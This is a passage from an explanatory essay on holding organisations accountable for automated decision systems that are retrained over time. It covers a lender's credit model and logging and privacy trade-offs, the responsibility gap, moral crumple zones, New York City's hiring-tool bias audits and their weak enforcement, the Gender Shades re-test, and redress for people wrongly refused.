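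The two-month delay was within the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Had it been seven months, a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period might have been unable to work out what its model had done. Organisations that usually take longer to discover their mistakes therefore need to keep their records for longer.

### Privacy and cost

A log that can reconstruct any refusal also holds detailed personal data on everyone who has applied. In one year the lender would collect the incomes and credit histories behind 120,000 applications, which a thief could use for fraud. EU data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. People who got their loan and never complained have the strongest objection, since the lender keeps their data mainly for the benefit of others.

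The lender can protect applicants by replacing each name in the log with a code and storing the key to the codes separately. Auditors could then study approval rates without learning who the applicants were, and the lender would use the key only to find an applicant's entry after a complaint. If the lender removed all identifying details instead, it could no longer find that entry. Income and credit history together can still identify a person, so the lender would also have to restrict who can read the coded entries.

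Alternatively, the lender could give each applicant a copy of the inputs, then delete its own copy after a few months and keep only a hash. An applicant who complained would produce the copy, and the regulator would check it against the hash. This would reduce what a thief could steal, but if an applicant lost the copy, the decision could not be reconstructed. Auditors also could not run a new version of the model on old applications.

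A lender can delete an applicant's data from a tamper-evident log by deleting the entry's contents and its secret random number but keeping its hash. Keeping the hash leaves the rest of the tree intact, and deleting the random number prevents anyone from using the hash to confirm a guess about the applicant. Lawyers may still dispute whether the hash counts as personal data.

Staff have privacy interests too. The log shows how long officer 17 spent on every file, and managers could use this to discipline officers or push them to work faster. Officers who expect this have a reason to avoid recording doubts or reversing a recommendation. The lender could store officers' names separately as well, and agree with staff that managers will look them up only to investigate a complaint.

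ISO/IEC acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. For the lender, storage is a minor expense. If each decision takes up 5 kilobytes, 10,000 decisions a month add up to 6 gigabytes over ten years. Keeping 120 monthly versions of a 100-megabyte model would add 12 gigabytes, and the total would still fit on an ordinary phone. A company that records video from cars, or every step of thousands of AI agents, has a much larger storage bill and may have to choose which events to keep in full.

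Staff time costs the lender more than storage. Old versions stop working when the software around them changes, so someone on staff has to test occasionally that April's version still runs and gives 592 for this applicant. Other staff have to answer complaints and control access. A small employer that screens 40 people a month could avoid most of this work by recording only its own recruiters' actions and having the vendor keep the old versions, as long as the contract obliges the vendor to rerun an old decision on request.

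## Who answers for a retrained system, and to whom

Even if the lender has tested every version, recorded every decision and given the regulator correct monthly impact ratios, the regulator still needs somebody who owes it an explanation, and the power to act if the explanation is poor. Some philosophers doubt that anybody can fairly be made to answer for a system that learns.

### The responsibility gap

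Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this doubt its best-known form:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator has that control.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither of them can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
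4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for those cases, and nobody else is available.

A manufacturer normally hands over control by telling the owner how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, Matthias holds the owner responsible. If the candle explodes, he holds the manufacturer responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. His example of a learning machine is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a system learns by trial and error, so better engineering would not remove all its mistakes.

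Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines. He also doubts that human supervision can close the responsibility gap, because people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast to follow. Society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance, but he thinks a growing number of such cases would threaten morality and liability law.

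The argument applies better to the lift than to the lender. Matthias is most concerned with machines that learn while in use, whereas the lender's staff can examine each new model before using it. They can't predict every decision, but they can run the model on last month's applications and count the refusals. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because a good average does not guarantee how one lift will behave. That objection is reasonable if the complaint concerns a single refusal, but if the complaint is that the lender approves 42% of group A and 33% of group B, the lender has to justify those statistics.

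### Answering for the decision to retrain

The most common reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but we blame the driver for deciding to drive. In the same way, the lender's managers can answer for choosing a model whose individual decisions they couldn't predict, and for retraining it every month. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But the lender has alternatives, such as keeping January's version or using a fixed scoring formula.

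The reply is weaker when nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is more likely after several uneventful updates. Suppose two banks merge in May and give their customers new account numbers, so accounts held for years look a month old in the credit records. In June, the lender retrains its model for the fifth time since the audit, and the new version gives more weight to account age. That month, 300 customers of the merged bank apply to the lender. May's version would have refused 180 of them, but June's refuses 240.

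The engineers chose the model's inputs long before the merger. The analyst who released June's version saw nothing unusual, because 60 extra refusals lower the overall approval rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Four retrainings had gone well, and no one intended to penalise these customers. If responsibility requires that someone foresaw this particular harm, Matthias seems to be right.

But even without foreseeing the merger, the managers could have known that some retraining would eventually go wrong. If each monthly update has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 72%. A manager who approves twelve updates a year should expect a bad version and prepare for it, for example by running the old and new versions on the same applications and checking whether decisions changed a lot for any group. A lender that skipped this test neglected something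 within its control, whereas one that ran it and still missed the problem deserves less blame, perhaps none.

A lender can owe an account even if it is blameless, because Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require guilt. The lender can explain why it retrained the system, how it tested the June version and what it will do for the customers it refused. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong, and the law could make a company liable for its software's mistakes in a similar way.

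The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves, so customers refused by a decision system would need another law to claim compensation.

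The remaining responsibility gap is a gap in blame. Some people will be harmed by a model that everyone built and tested carefully, and it would be unfair to punish an analyst just so that someone takes the blame. Once the lender learns of the problem in July, it no longer has that excuse, because continuing to use June's version is a knowing choice.

### When the provider makes the change

An employer that rents a language model to rank applicants has less control than the lender, because it doesn't decide when to retrain. Facchini argues that accountability normally depends on an unstated assumption that the organisation that explains a system also decides when it changes. This assumption doesn't hold for a rented model, and the result is what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. In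 Facchini's view, requiring the deployer to monitor the model constantly doesn't solve the problem, because the deployer neither makes the change nor sees it happen.

The employer and the provider can each answer part of what a rejected applicant might ask.

| Question | Employer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you use a language model for this job? | Can answer | Did not make this choice |
| What has changed in the model since the audit? | Often doesn't know | Can answer |
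| Did anyone test the new version on applications like mine? | Only if it ran its own tests | Only if it tested this use |
| Will you reconsider my application? | Can answer | Has no power to do so |

If nobody tested the new version on job applications, neither company can justify relying on it for hiring. The provider may reasonably say that it cannot test every way customers use a model, and the employer may say that it had no warning of the change. Even if both are right, the applicant still has no explanation.

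It seems best for the employer to answer to the applicant, whoever caused the problem. Otherwise, an employer could escape its duties by renting the software. The employer also still decides whether to run its own tests and whether to stop using the tool. The provider should in turn answer to the employer and to regulators for changes it makes. Large employers can write this into their contracts, but small ones will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, so they need a law that places the duty on the provider directly.

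Courts may also let people sue a system's provider, not just the customer using it, under older laws. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from the company Workday, to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday. The judge accepted that Workday could count as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, not whether the software discriminated.

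### Moral crumple zones

When responsibility is hard to assign, people may blame whoever was closest to the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

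Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators received much of the blame for misreading the situation, although the display had misled them. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them in an emergency.

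In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

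The driver in that case had a duty to watch the road and didn't, so the term "crumple zone" shouldn't excuse every careless operator. The outcome looks unfair because only the driver faced criminal charges, though the company had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly.

The lender's officer 17, who confirmed a refusal after 25 seconds, could end up in the same position, because the log records the officer but not the managers who set the pace of work. If the regulator accepts "a loan officer reviewed the file" as the lender's account, the officer takes the blame for a decision they had little influence over. The regulator could avoid this by asking how often officers overturn the model, what happens to officers who work slowly, and whether anyone told them that the model had changed.

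### The case against relying on human oversight

Many laws nevertheless depend on people like officer 17. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also found that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and then shift responsibility to front-line staff.

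Part of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public were given a risk score and predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The participants predicted less accurately than the score alone, could not reliably judge how accurate the score was, and responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. They were not judges and had only a short description of each defendant, so professionals might do better.

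Some field studies are more encouraging. The admissions officers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues barely responded to a changed score, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child welfare staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Experienced reviewers with other information and enough time can evidently resist a bad recommendation. Green's argument is strongest where reviewers lack both the information and the time, which is common in the high-volume work that organisations most want to automate.

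Even a careful reviewer sees one file at a time, so gaps between groups are nearly invisible. If officer 17 handles 70 files from each group in an hour in April, the officer would expect to see about 29 approvals in group A and 23 in group B. With so few files, the gap has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the officer couldn't reliably tell a nine-point gap from no gap. A reviewer can catch a missing bank account, but someone with the monthly figures has to catch the falling impact ratio.

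Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. He does not conclude that governments should remove people and automate everything. For a retrained system, the evidence on oversight would need updating, because reviewers who have learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss the next version's. Public reviews cause delay, and an agency could hardly hold one every month. It could instead get approval for a plan that limits the changes and sets out how it will test the reviewers.

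### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried to make employers answerable through a compulsory audit. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

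The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no passing score. The city's rules illustrate the calculation with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women in the example have an impact ratio of 0.33. That category has only 12 women, so the figure might be due to chance, but the rules would not stop the employer from using the tool even if there were thousands. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that under city guidance employers need not act on an audit's outcome.

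The rules also do little about retraining. They require a new audit after a year, but not after a change to the model. They also let an auditor combine several years of past data. Suppose a tool had January's selection rates of 40% and 35% for 30 months, then April's rates of 42% and 33% for the latest six. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the three-year ratio would be 0.86, although the version in use has a ratio of 0.79. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor may leave out some periods if the employer discloses this. The choice of period could therefore determine whether the published ratio is above four-fifths.

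Many tools do not have to be audited. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can argue that the tool needs no audit. Involving a recruiter thus reduces scrutiny of the software, which is close to what Green warned about.

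In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs was out of scope. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers named "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. One possible reason is that employers with worse results chose not to publish them or stopped using the tool.

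Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected the 44 reports they could find by early November 2024, which covered 116 audits. They note that even some auditors who did such audits have said they are not a complete evaluation of a hiring tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools during the period the New York State Comptroller audited. This is poor evidence that employers followed the law, because a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain, and the employer that broke the law may be the one that failed to tell them.

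Those who did want to complain had trouble reaching the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. In December 2025 the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

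A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of using an unaudited tool could in principle cost more than half a million dollars, but an employer has to weigh that against the chance of anyone noticing. Publishing a bad result also exposes the employer to lawsuits, because the law leaves candidates free to sue under other laws. Ogletree Deakins warns that an amendment to the state's human rights law makes it riskier to keep using a tool with a known disparate impact. An employer that expects weak enforcement may therefore consider it safer to publish nothing than to publish an honest audit.

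Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine described a strategy of applying existing laws to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More inspectors should find more missing reports, but the law would still let an employer keep a tool with a bad ratio.

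A New York City bill introduced in May would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, Hoodline reported. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The New York City Council (2025) approved an Office of Algorithmic Accountability for the city's own algorithms. In August, a state audit of its AI governance found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023, McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*.

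### The facial analysis re-test

An audit with no legal force produced faster results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The researchers told the companies about the findings before publishing them with the companies' names.

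Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
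| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies corrected the fault by replacing the model, which made the first audit's figures out of date, as happens with audits of changing systems. Without the second test, the public would have had to rely on the companies' own claim that they had corrected the fault.

The re-test can't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Facial analysis was improving quickly at the time, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before, so they may have improved too. The large differences between named and unnamed companies still make an effect likely. The re-test also used the same official portraits as the first test. A company could have concentrated on improving its results for that kind of picture, and good results on portraits are weak evidence of how a system handles blurred images from a security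 camera.

Amazon disputed the findings, partly by arguing that guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person. That distinction was correct, but it did not explain why Amazon's product made so many more mistakes on one group in the task the researchers tested. Diakopoulos observes that a company has less room to contest what an audit means when it can't fault the audit's quality.

### Why one audit changed more than the other

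Every company's product was tested on the same photographs, so a customer or journalist could see that Microsoft's did worse on some people than on others, and later that Amazon's did worse than Microsoft's. New York's employers publish their figures on separate websites, in reports based on different data, if they publish at all, so a reader who finds a ratio of 0.86 has little to compare it with. Raji and Buolamwini also chose which companies to test, whereas New York's employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

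Meta's civil rights audit shows that publicity and a named target are not enough by themselves to hold a company accountable. The audit named Meta and attracted critical headlines, but the company chose which recommendations to accept. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color Of Change compared the recommendations to "a road map without a vehicle", according to the German Marshall Fund. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, later defended it, saying it had produced important results.

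The facial analysis companies had an easier problem to fix than Meta did. They could reduce errors without giving up any business, and doing so made their products better and easier to sell. Meta's auditors wanted costly and controversial changes to how the company handled political speech. The lender's situation is in between. Correcting the account dates of the merged bank's customers would probably bring in good borrowers. Narrowing the gap between groups A and B might mean lending to people whom the model rates as risky, and the lender may resist until a forum can penalize it for refusing.

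That forum does not have to be a regulator. Facial analysis companies had a reason to respond because their customers could switch to a competitor. A rejected job applicant can't put the same pressure on an employer, because the applicant doesn't buy the software. Where the people affected have no market power, somebody else needs the authority to fine the company, suspend the tool or order a correction. New York's department has some of that authority, but can use it only against employers that skip the audit or the notices, not against those whose audit reveals a bad ratio.

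### Redress for people already refused

The bias audits and the facial analysis re-test provided no remedy for people the software had already treated badly. A better version helps future applicants, but someone who lost a job or a loan because of the old version needs a new decision, compensation or both.

New York's law offers candidates little of this. The city's rules don't require employers to provide an alternative selection process, although DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting one. Fines go to the city. A candidate can still sue under discrimination law, but that takes time and money, and the employer usually holds the evidence needed. In October 2026 the city announced a bill to let residents sue over unfair business practices (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026). The bill may help borrowers and other customers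 more than job applicants.

To find the people owed redress, the lender should first rescore all 300 applicants from the merged bank with the correct account dates. That includes the 180 whom May's version would also have refused, because the false dates may have affected both versions' decisions. Suppose 75 of June's 240 refusals turn into approvals. The lender can offer those 75 people a loan, but some will have borrowed elsewhere. If all 75 had borrowed 10,000 at an interest rate five percentage points higher, the mistake would have cost them up to 500 each in the first year, or up to 37,500 in total.

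A regulator could order the lender to pay that sum even if nobody was to blame, because the lender profits from automated decisions and can spread the cost of their mistakes more easily than 75 applicants can. An additional fine would make sense only if the lender had skipped its tests or ignored a warning. Separating compensation from punishment also gives staff less reason to hide a bad version, because reporting it early would limit how many people the lender has to repay and wouldn't automatically expose anyone to a penalty.
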